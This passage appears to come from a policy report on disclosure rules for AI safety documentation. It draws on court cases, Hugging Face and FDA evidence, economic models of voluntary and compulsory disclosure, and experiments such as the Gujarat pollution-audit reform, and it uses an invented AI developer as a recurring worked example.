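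The free-speech claim matters most for safety documentation, and its outcome depends on which of three tests a court applies. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) explains the tests. Under strict scrutiny, the state must show that a law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws survive. For commercial speech, courts often use an intermediate test, under which the law must directly advance a substantial interest without being more extensive than necessary. The most lenient test, which most disclosure laws pass, covers purely factual and uncontroversial disclosures that do not unduly burden a business.

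On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. According to the extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), he found that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people choose between AI models. He said it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could use such information. But he applied the intermediate test instead of the lenient one, and thought xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing" once both sides had produced more evidence.

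xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard the case on 18 November. It had not published a decision by 28 November, and the law remains in force, as Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reports. At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The appeal concerns only whether to suspend the law for now, so a ruling may leave the main constitutional questions open.

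Legal experts worry that a broad ruling might still undo transparency requirements across the country, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. SB 53 looks more exposed than AB 2013 in one respect, because it requires a summary of catastrophic-risk assessments, which looks rather like an opinion on risk. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to require facts instead of judgments, and they point out that the Ninth Circuit has already blocked a California law that made online services give opinions on the risks their products pose to children. However, judges in a social media case suggested that a state may require companies to publish policies they already have, which might protect at least part of the duty to publish a safety framework.

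These rulings push legislators towards requiring documents that are easy to defend in court but less useful to readers. Such documents can state plain facts, like a model's release date, but may leave out the most important part of a system card, which is the judgment of whether the model could help someone make a weapon.

### The AI Act on Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts millions of models, datasets and small applications, mostly from individuals, or organisations far smaller than OpenAI. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) searched about 4.2 million cards, collected from the site in September 2026, for references to the AI Act. After false matches were removed, 1,394 cards (0.033%) mentioned it.

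Of the 1,012 model cards in this group, 955 contained statements about compliance or responsibility. Often the owner simply said in a sentence or two that the model complied, or that users were responsible for following the law. Few of the statements explained how the owner had complied. Nine cards across the whole site included a claim that the Act or parts of it did not apply, and in one of these the owner mistook a figure in non-binding guidance for a legal threshold.

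The low total does not show that developers are ignoring the law, because a card can contain everything the Act requires without naming it. The Act's documentation duties also do not cover most of what people upload, such as a student's small image classifier. As in New York, nobody knows how many cards the law covers. Developers who do mention the Act tend to say they comply without giving readers a way to check.

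Users did not make up for the lack of official checks. The researchers found 15 discussions that alleged violations, and one user had started ten of them. Other users reported that person as a spammer in three cases. The Act seems to have had a stronger effect in one case. The owner of Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1, two older image models, withdrew support for them partly to prepare for the Act's requirements. As with the employer that gave up hiring tools in New York, the law affected what was available without producing a document.

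### Medical devices with a full file and a thin summary

In the US, most AI medical devices, such as software that checks brain scans for strokes, reach the market through a process called 510(k). The manufacturer must persuade the FDA that its device is as safe and effective as a similar one already on sale, and it may not sell the device until the agency agrees. Reviewers can put an application on hold and ask for more evidence.

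The public usually sees only a short summary, and several teams have found that these summaries leave out important information. *How Medical AI Devices Are Evaluated* (Wu et al., 2021) examined the summaries of 130 devices and found that 59 did not give the number of cases in the tests. *A Scoping Review of Reporting Gaps in FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices* (Muralidharan et al., 2024) covered 692 devices and found that only 46.1% of the documents gave detailed performance results and 3.6% reported the race or ethnicity of the people studied. Doctors need this kind of information to decide whether a device will work for their patients.

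*Evaluating Transparency in AI/ML Model Characteristics for FDA-Reviewed Medical Devices* (2025) scored about 1,000 devices on 17 points, such as whether each device's summary described the training data and the model's accuracy. The average score was 3.3. Scores rose by less than one point after the FDA and its partners issued guidance on good practice in 2021.

A strict FDA review can still produce a thin public summary because the application and the summary serve different readers. The manufacturer needs the FDA's permission to sell the device, so it has good reason to answer the reviewers' questions. It gains little by telling the public more than the rules require, and doing so may help a competitor, who can study the summary and then use the device as the comparison for its own application. The law also protects trade secrets in the application from disclosure.

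Researchers who score the public summaries of FDA-cleared devices cannot tell whether the agency saw good evidence. A sample size missing from a summary may be in the confidential file. But clearance doesn't prove that the evidence was strong, since many devices are cleared through the FDA's 510(k) process without a new clinical trial.

### How far these cases apply to frontier models

The frontier laws have a clearer scope than Local Law 144 because they cover developers that used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. But many companies no longer publish that figure, so if a large developer releases a model without a report, the public may not know whether it broke the law or stayed below the threshold. Officials could find out by asking, which is realistic for a handful of frontier developers but not for every employer in New York.

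The liability problem probably applies to safety documents too, although the lawsuits would be different. Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer, writes in its card that its model gives useful help with dangerous pathogens. If someone later uses the model in an attack, the victims' lawyers will quote that sentence, so Larkfield's own lawyers would want a vaguer one. But a frank card can also help a company by showing that it warned people and took precautions. The pressure to be vague is therefore weaker than it is for pirated books, where admitting their use has no such benefit.

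The FDA's system most resembles the EU's Model Report, which goes to officials in full while the public may get only a summary. This could work well for tests involving biological weapons, since publishing some details would help an attacker. But it depends on reviewers who can understand the file and refuse consent. The FDA has a large scientific staff and can keep a device off the market, while the AI Office has a small team and cannot withhold consent to a launch.

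## Economic models of voluntary and compulsory disclosure

Some New York employers appear to have withheld bad audits, and several AI developers described their training data too vaguely to help a plaintiff. Economists have modelled such disclosure decisions for more than forty years. In their simplest model, companies with anything good to report publish it voluntarily, and buyers can infer that the silent ones have nothing good to report, so a government has no reason to require disclosure. AI safety meets few of the conditions for that result. But the same research also contains a serious objection to compulsory disclosure, which is that companies may prefer not to investigate if they must publish whatever they find.

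### Why silence should look suspicious

Suppose five companies each sell a model, and each knows how safe its own model is. If buyers knew too, they would pay $100 for the safest and $80, $60, $40 and $20 for the others. Buyers can't tell which models are safer, but any company can prove its model's safety for free by publishing test results that anyone can check.

At first nobody publishes, so buyers pay the average, $60, for every model. The companies with the $100 and $80 models publish because they can then charge more. Buyers realise that the remaining models are worth $60, $40 and $20, and will pay only the average, $40. The company with the $60 model now publishes as well. That lowers the average for the unpublished models to $30, so the company with the $40 model also publishes. Only the company with the worst model stays silent, and buyers know that its model is worth $20.

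Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published versions of this argument in 1981, and economists call the process unravelling. If it worked for AI, buyers could learn as much from a missing system card as from an honest one, and a duty to publish would only add costs. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a survey of this research, lists eight assumptions behind the result, none of which fully holds for AI safety.

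| Assumption | AI safety |
|---|---|
| Quality has a single dimension | A model can be useless to weapon-makers and still deceive its users |
| Sellers fully know their own quality | Tests can miss dangerous abilities |
| Disclosure costs nothing | A card can help competitors, attackers and plaintiffs |
| Competing sellers do not react to each other strategically | A few large developers watch each other closely |
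| Buyers will pay for any improvement in quality | Many customers pay for ability, and some dislike safeguards |
| Buyers all want the same thing | A hospital and a games studio have different worries |
| Buyers draw the right conclusion from silence | Many users probably never look for a card |
| Buyers know the range of quality on the market | Even experts disagree about how dangerous current models are |

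### Where unravelling stops

Disclosure costs alone can stop the process partway. Grossman and Oliver Hart in 1980, and Boyan Jovanovic in 1982, showed that when disclosure is costly, only companies above a certain level of quality disclose. Suppose publishing costs each of the five companies $25 per sale. The companies with the $100 and $80 models still publish. The company with the $60 model would keep only $35 if it published, so it stays silent and gets $40, the same price buyers pay for the worst model.

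Jovanovic also concluded that compulsory disclosure is wasteful if cost is the only reason for not disclosing. This conclusion is hard to apply to AI because part of what a developer counts as a cost is not a loss to society. For example, if a candid safety document helps an injured person win a lawsuit, the damages are a transfer from the developer to that person.

A company may also be silent because it has nothing to report, and Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that this possibility protects companies with bad news. Suppose only five of ten companies have tested their models, with the same range of results as before. The five untested models are worth $60 on average. If the companies with the $40 and $20 models also stay silent, buyers can't tell them apart from the companies that haven't tested, and the seven silent companies' models are worth about $51 on average. Both companies with bad results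 would rather take $51 than publish, so they stay silent.

Someone reading a system card is in a similar position. If the card doesn't mention a particular danger, the reader cannot tell whether the developer got a bad result or never ran the test. Requiring developers to list every test they had run, even without the results, would help and would take little extra work. Readers could then treat a listed test with no published result as bad news, and unravelling could start again.

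Voluntary disclosure also depends on buyers noticing when a company discloses nothing. *Products Liability, Signaling and Disclosure* finds that even a small share of buyers who always assume a product is safe weakens companies' incentive to disclose. Putting information where buyers will see it can help with inattention. *Digitizing Disclosure* found that when San Francisco's restaurant hygiene scores appeared on the review site Yelp, purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to the others. A prominent alert reduced them by a further 9%. A safety result next to a model's price would probably reach more buyers than one deep inside a 200-page model card.

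The most serious problem is that the people at risk are often not the buyers. A software company that uses a model from Larkfield, the invented developer, to write code has little reason to pay extra for a model that would not help a bioterrorist. Even if every customer read every model card, Larkfield would lose few sales by staying silent about pathogens. Market pressure should therefore produce documents that cover a model's capabilities more fully than its catastrophic risks, which is roughly what the surveys of voluntary documents found.

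A law that makes Larkfield publish its pathogen results cannot make customers care about them. Golan, Kuchler and Krissoff similarly conclude in *Do Food Labels Make a Difference* that compulsory food labels are usually better at filling gaps in buyers' knowledge than at dealing with harm to others, such as environmental damage. For catastrophic risk, then, someone other than the customer has to read the document and be able to act on it.

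Competitors can also share an interest in not disclosing risks. Dranove and Jin point out that even the makers of less harmful cigarettes were reluctant to disclose long-term harm, because disclosure would reduce demand for all cigarettes. The comparison with AI is limited, since some AI developers have been much more open about the dangers of their whole industry.

### Salad dressing before and after compulsory labels

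The market for salad dressing nearly met the conditions for unravelling, because manufacturers could measure fat cheaply and buyers usually ate the dressing themselves. Manufacturers could choose whether to use nutrition labels until a 1990 US law made them compulsory on most foods.

Mathios (2000), in *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices*, used labels and supermarket scanner data on salad dressings from before and after nutrition labelling became mandatory. Before the mandate, every low-fat dressing had a nutrition label but most of the higher-fat dressings had none, so unravelling had begun with the best products but was incomplete.

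According to Dranove and Jin's summary, fat content varied widely among the unlabelled dressings, and the fattiest ones lost significant sales once labels became mandatory. If shoppers had already assumed the worst about unlabelled bottles, the labels would not have reduced those sales. Mathios regards voluntary disclosure as an important market mechanism, and it did help shoppers find the best products. But it did not let them identify the worst ones, which are the main concern of safety policy.

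### Hygiene cards in restaurant windows

In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station used hidden cameras to show dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later, the county voted to give every restaurant a card with a hygiene grade after its next inspection. Some cities in the county made restaurants display the card almost immediately. In others, display was voluntary until the city adopted the rule.

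*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) used these differences to measure the effect of the grade cards. Inspection scores rose 4.40 points out of 100 where display was compulsory and 3.25 where it was voluntary. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not respond to changes in its hygiene. Under compulsory display, revenue rose 5.7% at restaurants with an A and 0.7% at those with a B, and fell 1% at those with a C. Hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell about 20%.

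The small gap between 4.40 and 3.25 points could mean that a standard format backed by official inspection achieves most of the benefit without compulsion. Jin and Leslie warn against relying on this interpretation, because restaurants in the voluntary cities may have expected disclosure to become mandatory soon and prepared for it.

Officials in many places cited the fall in hospital admissions when they introduced restaurant grades. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, found that the evidence does not support crediting the grades for that fall. A large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California a few years earlier and was fading when grading began. In 1998, the rate of reported salmonella fell by about 20% in Los Angeles but by about 41% in neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade restaurants. When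 Ho and colleagues applied the original method to the rest of Southern California, where no county had changed its grading rules, they found the same apparent benefit.

In a reply under the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) showed that the fall was still pronounced when they compared Los Angeles with central and northern California, but not with the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the cards might also have affected nearby counties. The outbreak is a more convincing explanation, since the decline began well before the cards existed.

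Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the inspection scores or the revenue figures. Their criticism still weakens the finding about scores, because Jin and Leslie had used the hospital data to rule out more generous scoring by inspectors. A product's safety score can likewise improve without the product becoming safer. *Fudging the Nudge*, an analysis of more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions, also found flaws in the design and practice of restaurant grading. There is fairly good evidence that diners responded to the cards, but no good evidence that fewer of them fell ill.

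Dranove and Jin report that larger drinking water suppliers in Massachusetts reduced their total violations by 30% to 44% after a law required them to mail customers a report on contaminants.

Maricopa County in Arizona tried voluntary restaurant grades in 2011. Before each routine inspection, a restaurant decided whether to receive a grade and have the county post it online. Posting was free, and the inspector's detailed findings went online either way. *Incomplete Disclosure* (Bederson, Jin and colleagues, 2016) found that only 58% of inspections led to a posted grade. Of the restaurants that declined, 49% would have earned an A.

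Among restaurants with an A, those with better inspection records and Yelp reviews were less likely to post the grade. Bederson and colleagues think the best restaurants were showing that they didn't need it. The setting is an imperfect test of unravelling, because a restaurant had to choose whether to disclose its grade before knowing it. Even so, diners who assumed that every restaurant without a posted grade was dirty would often have been wrong, so non-disclosure can be a poor guide to quality even when disclosure is almost free.

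### Why a company might prefer not to test

When companies don't disclose what they know, a legislature could require them to publish it. A company can then comply but run fewer tests, so that it has less to disclose. Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite analysed this problem in 1985 for tests that cost nothing, and Steven Shavell examined costly tests in 1994. Dranove and Jin give the example of a drug company that limits its studies of side effects because it would have to disclose all the findings.

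Polinsky and Shavell (2012), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, model a company that can pay to learn how harmful its product is. Buyers cannot see whether a silent company has tested. In an invented example, a developer called Larkfield has a new AI model that is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. Larkfield will earn $100 million if buyers know the model is safe, $20 million if they know it is dangerous, and $50 million if they know nobody has tested it. A proper test costs $20 million.

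If disclosure is voluntary, Larkfield can hide a bad result. Buyers suspect that some silent companies are doing this, so a company that stays silent earns only $40 million.

| Rule | Average earnings with a test, before its cost | Earnings without a test | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory disclosure | $60m (average of $100m and $20m) | $50m | $10m |
| Voluntary disclosure | $70m (average of $100m and $40m) | $40m | $30m |

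Larkfield runs the $20 million test under voluntary disclosure but not under compulsory disclosure. Compulsory disclosure makes the test less valuable to Larkfield because the company can no longer hide a bad result, and because skipping the test no longer makes buyers suspicious. They assume that a silent company has no test result to report.

Let π(h) be the company's profit when buyers believe the expected harm is h. Under compulsory disclosure, a test is worth E[π(h)] − π(E[h]), the average profit when buyers know the result minus the profit when they assume average harm. Under voluntary disclosure, the company can stay silent and earn π(s), where s is the harm that buyers infer from silence. It discloses a result only when doing so is more profitable, so the test is worth E[max(π(h), π(s))] − π(s). Polinsky and Shavell prove that, in their model, a test is always worth more under voluntary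 disclosure.

In the basic economic model, either voluntary or compulsory disclosure can be better for society. Voluntary disclosure leads companies to test more, so buyers hear about more good results, while compulsory disclosure makes companies reveal the bad results they already have. For catastrophic risks, bad results matter far more than good ones, which favours compulsory disclosure. But the model leaves out a benefit of private testing. A developer that discovers a danger can add safeguards before release, even if it never tells anyone why.

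The objection has less force for tests that developers need anyway. A company will measure how well its model writes code whatever the law requires, because customers ask. The objection is more worrying for expensive tests meant mainly to find danger, such as long trials in which biologists work through weapons scenarios. Companies already have too little reason to run these. Polinsky and Shavell find that, under compulsory disclosure, a test is worth only half as much to the company as to society if demand is linear. They count only harm to buyers, so the gap would usually be wider for a product that can also hurt everyone else.

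### How a duty to test changes the result

Under compulsory disclosure, Larkfield skips the test because it costs $20 million and is worth only $10 million. If there is also a separate duty to test, Larkfield runs the test if it expects to lose more than $10 million by ignoring that duty, and it must then publish the result, good or bad. Polinsky and Shavell agree that disclosure should be compulsory if a government can perfectly regulate testing, but they doubt that governments know enough to do so.

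Their examples come from ordinary products. US rules require bicycle manufacturers to test brakes for a rider who weighs 150 pounds, but not for a heavier one. Mattress manufacturers must test for fire resistance against a flame for 30 minutes, but don't have to test whether the smoke is toxic. A badly written duty to test for pathogen risk would have the same weakness, because Larkfield could meet it with the flawed test behind its misleading card.

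The EU comes closer than California to solving this problem. Its AI Act requires state-of-the-art evaluations, while SB 53 mainly holds a company to its own promises, so a developer that would rather not know what evaluations would show can promise to do few of them.

Either kind of duty depends on someone finding out whether a company tested and what it learned. Polinsky and Shavell assume that private auditors can't reliably find this out, while a state can demand documents and make people testify under oath. That is a good argument for giving an authority investigative powers, even if the authority rarely reads the documents before release.

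Companies may also put their effort into whatever the law makes them report. Dranove and Jin describe research on US nursing homes after the government began publishing some measures of their quality. The homes did not improve significantly on the published measures, and they got worse on the unpublished ones. SB 53's narrow definition of catastrophic risk could similarly draw testers away from dangers outside it, such as harm to children.

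In theory, liability for accidents could replace some disclosure regulation. Under strict liability, a company pays for all the harm its product causes, however careful it was. Polinsky and Shavell show that compulsory and voluntary disclosure then lead to the same outcome, because buyers can count on compensation and the company wants to know its own costs. Under negligence rules, a careful company pays nothing, so the outcomes can differ again. *Products Liability, Signaling and Disclosure* finds that the choice between compulsory disclosure and liability depends on how much liability the company faces. Liability for a catastrophe is limited by what a developer could pay, so it cannot fully replace testing and disclosure.

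### When breaking the rule pays

A company that cares only about money will break a documentation rule when

G > p × (F + L)

where G is the gain from breaking the rule, p is the chance that somebody catches the company, F is the penalty and L is everything else it loses if caught, such as customers.

In this invented example, a developer has revenue of $20 billion a year, and 5% of it, or $1 billion, depends on a new model. Finishing the safety documents properly would delay the release by seven days. The revenue at stake is $1 billion × 7 ÷ 365, or about $19 million.

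SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation. If the penalty is the only cost, the developer gains about $18 million even if it is certain to be caught. The state would have to prove 20 separate violations to remove the gain. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of turnover would be $600 million, which deters the developer if the chance of detection is above about 3% ($19 million divided by $600 million).

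The chance of detection needed to deter the developer depends on the assumptions. The next table gives this chance with the penalty alone and with the penalty plus $100 million in lost business if the developer is caught.

| Situation | Revenue at stake | $1m penalty | $600m penalty | $1m penalty plus $100m lost business | $600m penalty plus $100m lost business |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-day delay, 5% of revenue depends on the model | $19m | Cannot deter | 3% | 19% | 3% |
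| Seven-day delay, 50% of revenue depends on the model | $192m | Cannot deter | 32% | Cannot deter | 27% |
| 90-day delay, 5% of revenue depends on the model | $247m | Cannot deter | 41% | Cannot deter | 35% |

Reputation matters much more in California than in the EU because California's penalty is so small. Developers posted cards for their main models in 2026 even though the maximum penalty was trivial for them. They may fear other losses, or the documents may delay them very little. A company can write most of a card during testing, in which case it gains almost nothing by skipping the card.

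A developer also has an incentive to mislead when an honest test result would delay release by 90 days while it builds safeguards. It stands to gain $247 million by softening its conclusion, and it is much less likely to be caught than if it published late, because proving a published conclusion false may take an insider or a subpoena. A fine that easily deters a late document may therefore fail to deter a misleading one.

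These calculations use the EU's maximum fine, and an actual fine could be much smaller. If the developer expects a $60 million fine, the seven-day case requires a 32% chance of detection. The revenue figures overstate the gain, though, because running a model costs money and some customers would buy it a week later anyway.

Liability can deter a company even if nobody notices that the document is missing. If skipping the safety work adds a 1% chance of a $2 billion court judgment, the expected loss is $20 million, slightly more than the company gains by releasing a week early. But managers may dismiss a risk that small, or expect to have left the company before any case reaches court.

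A release condition works by reducing the gain from breaking the rule instead of raising the penalty. If an authority can take the model off the market after two days, the developer earns about $5 million from the violation instead of $19 million, and it has to explain to its customers why the product has disappeared. It is therefore a strong remedy for a missing document. It is much less effective against a false one, because the developer can use it to meet the condition and start selling.

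## Experiments on disclosure and auditing

A company can meet a release condition with a false document, so it matters what makes people write truthful ones. A few experiments show how readers react to nondisclosure, how auditors behave when they are no longer paid by the firm they audit, and what effect a reminder or a checklist has by itself.

### A guessing game about silence

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) turns the unravelling argument into a two-player game. The sender sees a number and either reveals it or stays silent, and the receiver then guesses it. The receiver earns more for a more accurate guess, and the sender earns more for a higher one. Under full unravelling, only a sender with the lowest number would stay silent.

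In the experiment, senders revealed favourable numbers and hid unfavourable ones, and many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence. An invented example shows why that stops unravelling. Suppose the number is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 5, and senders hide the 1s and 2s. Silent senders then have an average of 1.5. If receivers guess 2.2 instead, staying silent is slightly better for a sender with a 2 and much better for a sender with a 1, so neither has a reason to disclose.

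The senders seem to have understood this. Their beliefs about how receivers would guess were accurate on average, and how much they withheld depended strongly on those beliefs. They were exploiting the receivers' trust, so telling senders more about the theory would probably not have made them more open.

Receivers trusted silent senders too much when they did not get repeated feedback. Someone who learns the hidden number after every round can correct this mistake, but readers of system cards rarely get such feedback. This favours a duty to publish, which doesn't rely on readers to interpret missing information correctly. But senders in the game knew their number without having to pay for a test, and could only reveal it or stay silent. The results therefore don't apply to developers that avoid testing or publish misleading results.

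### Compulsory pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on misleading results comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to file an annual environmental audit. The plant hires an auditor, who visits three times, measures pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the state's pollution board. Plants that do not file risk closure and losing water and electricity, and auditors who file false reports can lose their certification.

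These penalties are harsher than any in SB 53, yet the regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the audits were unreliable. Plants reported paying about $480 for an audit on average, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly $800, so some auditors could not have been taking all the measurements they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the pollution board to test a different system for two years. Their sample was all 473 plants in two industrial regions that appeared to need an audit. They left 240 plants, chosen at random, under the usual system. For the other 233, they made four changes:

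- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditors a flat fee of about $900 from a central pool, so no money came from the plant.
- They had independent engineering colleges repeat 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, typically about ten days after the auditor's.
- In the second year, they tied the fee to accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors earned $700 per audit and the most accurate half earned $1,050.

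Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the usual system, without warning the auditors. This let the researchers compare the auditors' reports with the plants' actual pollution in both groups.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit for airborne dust, but the repeat readings showed that 59% exceeded it. Most of the auditors' figures were just below the limit, low enough for a plant to pass but not so low as to look suspicious.

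| Measure | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Plants that filed an audit, first year | 74% | 70% |
| Plants that filed an audit, second year | 64% | 70% |
| Dust readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Dust readings just below the limit, according to the repeat visits | 19% | 14% |
| Extra readings that passed in the audits but not on the repeat visits, all pollutants | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |

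The reform cut false passes by about 80%, a very large effect given that it didn't change the legal duty to file. Auditors still reported far more dust readings just below the limit than the colleges did, so some false passes remained.

Some audit firms worked for plants in both groups at the same time, including 15 of the 34 firms active in the second year. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a passing reading at a plant in the reformed system than at one in the usual system. They were more honest when the plant did not choose and pay them, so the usual system's problem was mainly its incentives, not a shortage of honest auditors.

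Pollution also fell, though this result is less certain. About six months after the last audits, average readings at the reformed plants were 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. That gap partly reflects a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the highest readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed.

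The dirtiest plants made most of the pollution cuts, which fits how the pollution board punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases when a reading was up to 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% when it was above ten times the limit. An accurate report changed a plant's behaviour only when the plant expected the regulator to act on it. A truthful system card would have less effect in California, where SB 53 sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be.

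### Which part of the reform did the work

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together because they had too few plants to test each one separately. The experiment therefore can't show how much each change contributed, but the timing and the behaviour of particular auditors offer some clues.

The accuracy bonus has the strongest evidence of an effect of its own. Reported pollution at the reformed plants had been falling during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants when the bonus began. The bonus probably made auditors more honest, although any other change that affected only the reformed plants at the same time could have produced the same jump. The bonus cannot explain the whole effect, because auditors at the reformed plants were already reporting higher pollution than those at the other plants in the first year.

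The evidence for the repeat visits is weaker. Auditors reported more accurately at plants under the usual system when a college had recently re-checked their work, perhaps because they realised that someone might check those plants too.

Extra money alone is unlikely to explain the greater honesty, because audit firms that worked in both groups were richer in both but more honest in only one. There is no separate evidence on random assignment or central payment, but there is good reason to think they matter. If a plant can replace its auditor, the auditor gains business from a reputation for leniency, and occasional re-checks may not outweigh that incentive.

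This is relevant to the audits that Illinois will require. The law has rules on auditors' independence, but the developer chooses the auditor and can choose another the next year. Nobody has to repeat the auditor's work. Gujarat's usual system also had safeguards, including a rule that no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, but they did not prevent widespread false reporting. Auditors of AI companies may have more to lose from a scandal, since there will be few of them and their clients are famous. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation works better in concentrated markets, but note that it has not kept American financial reporting reliably honest.

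Better checking did not get more plants to file. About 30% of plants in each group filed no audit, despite the threat of closure. They usually claimed the rule did not apply to them, as did most of the New York employers who answered researchers. Especially dirty plants under the usual system also appear to have avoided the audit altogether. When the researchers chose their sample, the pollution board, like New York City, had no definitive list of who had to file.

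The experiment had no group of plants that could choose whether to file, so it cannot show whether compulsory audits were better than voluntary ones. However, it shows that a compulsory audit report by a paid outside auditor can still be wrong about a simple physical measurement.

AI test results would be harder to re-check than chimney emissions readings. The colleges measured the same pollutants in the same places and in the same way as the auditors, but outsiders often can't confirm that the model they are using is the one the developer tested. Repeating a test also doesn't expose a bad method, though it does catch made-up figures. A re-checker who followed the procedure of Larkfield, the hypothetical company that counted refusals as wrong answers, would get the same reassuring score. They would need the freedom to test the model differently.

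### Prompting people to complete a model card

Other researchers have tried to improve documentation without making it mandatory. *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation* (Bhat, Coursey and colleagues, 2022) introduces DocML, a tool that displays the sections of a model card beside the code while a data scientist works. The tool explains each section, links to good examples, and warns the user about empty sections before the card is exported.

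Sixteen participants worked in two randomly assigned groups of eight, one with the tool and one without. All of them had heard about model cards beforehand. They first completed a poor model card and then updated the documentation for a new model, with about 20 minutes for each task.

Three people in the DocML group added something about ethics, such as the use of race as an input, and nobody in the other group did. This suggests that the tool may have helped, but if three of the 16 participants would have mentioned ethics anyway, there was a one-in-ten chance that all three would be in the DocML group. A technical fault also kept one of the three from opening the tool until the end of the second task, so the tool is unlikely to fully explain that person's work.

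DocML did not make the cards more accurate. The researchers had planted three contradictions between the card and the code. Participants with DocML fixed nine of a possible 24, and those without it fixed ten. The prompts may have reminded people of topics they would have skipped, but did not get them to check the card's existing text.

Bhat and colleagues also examined 132 existing model documents and found that weaker prompting had achieved very little. Hugging Face calls each model's main description a "model card" and offers training in writing one, but the sampled cards contained about as much as documents on the code-sharing site GitHub that never mentioned model cards.

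Developers might write better model cards if users rewarded them for it. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) describes a test of whether better cards increase downloads. A Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and the researchers compared the models' weekly downloads with those of similar models that still had poor cards. The results differed between two batches of models, and the researchers thought the small sample might be partly responsible. Even a clear rise in downloads would have shown only that users like documentation, since the models' own developers had not written the cards.

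Writing a model card is also getting easier. Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026), in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, had a language model draft cards for 48 models from their papers and technical files. Just over half of the drafts were entirely correct, and most of the others had only minor errors. The drafts differed most from the originals in sections requiring judgment, such as caveats and recommendations. All 48 models were popular and already well documented, so the tool would probably do worse with an obscure one. A developer with such a tool can hardly argue that filling in a template takes too long. But the tool can't make up for tests the developer never ran, and its use makes a completed template weaker evidence that anyone thought about the risks.

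### A compulsory checklist that nobody checked

The experiment that comes closest to comparing guidance with compulsion was done in scientific publishing. The ARRIVE guidelines list what researchers should report about experiments on animals, such as how they assigned animals to groups. Many journals endorse the guidelines, but authors often ignore them.

In *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance*, Hair, Macleod and colleagues (2019) randomly divided 1,689 manuscripts submitted to *PLOS ONE* into two groups. The journal handled half as usual, encouraging authors to follow the guidelines. It told the other authors that their manuscripts could not advance until they completed a checklist giving the page where they covered each item. Trained reviewers who did not know each paper's group then scored the accepted papers, 340 from the usual process and 332 from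 the checklist group.

No paper in either group met every requirement. Of 38 items, only the description of how the animals were kept improved. The share of papers that described this properly rose from 52.1% to 74.1%.

The journal did not enforce its requirement, so the result does not show that compulsion fails. Manuscripts went forward even when their authors had ignored two requests for the checklist, and no one compared completed checklists with the manuscripts. Most authors complied, so the lack of checking is probably the bigger reason for the result. *Reporting of 3Rs Approaches in Preclinical Animal Experimental Studies* found the same weakness in three published papers that came with a checklist, where the authors' claims did not always match what they had reported.

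Hair and colleagues note that reporting did improve significantly at ten Nature journals, compared with similar journals, after the Nature journals made a different checklist compulsory. The comparison was not randomised, and the Nature journals may have been changing in other ways. They also asked for the checklist at the first revision, when authors are closer to publication and have more reason to take an editor's request seriously.

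### An experiment that nobody has run

No published experiment appears to have compared compulsion with guidance for AI safety documents, but a site such as Hugging Face could run a useful trial with smaller developers. It could randomly place organisations that upload language models into one of four groups:

| | No repeat tests | Random repeat tests |
|---|---|---|
| **Guidance** | Template and reminders | Template and reminders, plus a 20% chance that an outsider repeats a reported test |
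| **Release condition** | The model stays private until the card is complete | The same condition, plus a 20% chance of a repeat test |

This design would separate the effect of compulsion from the effect of checking, which neither the Gujarat experiment nor the journal trial could do. The site would have to enforce the condition, which *PLOS ONE* did not do, and pay the outside testers itself. Randomising by organisation would stop a developer from moving a model to whichever of its accounts had the easier rules.

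Researchers would then use their own tests to measure the accuracy of a random sample of cards from all four groups. They should also count missing cards, models that developers moved to another site, and cards that were out of date six months later. If 50% of cards were accurate under guidance, detecting a rise to 60% would require roughly 390 organisations in each group. That is expensive but feasible if the tests are mostly automatic.

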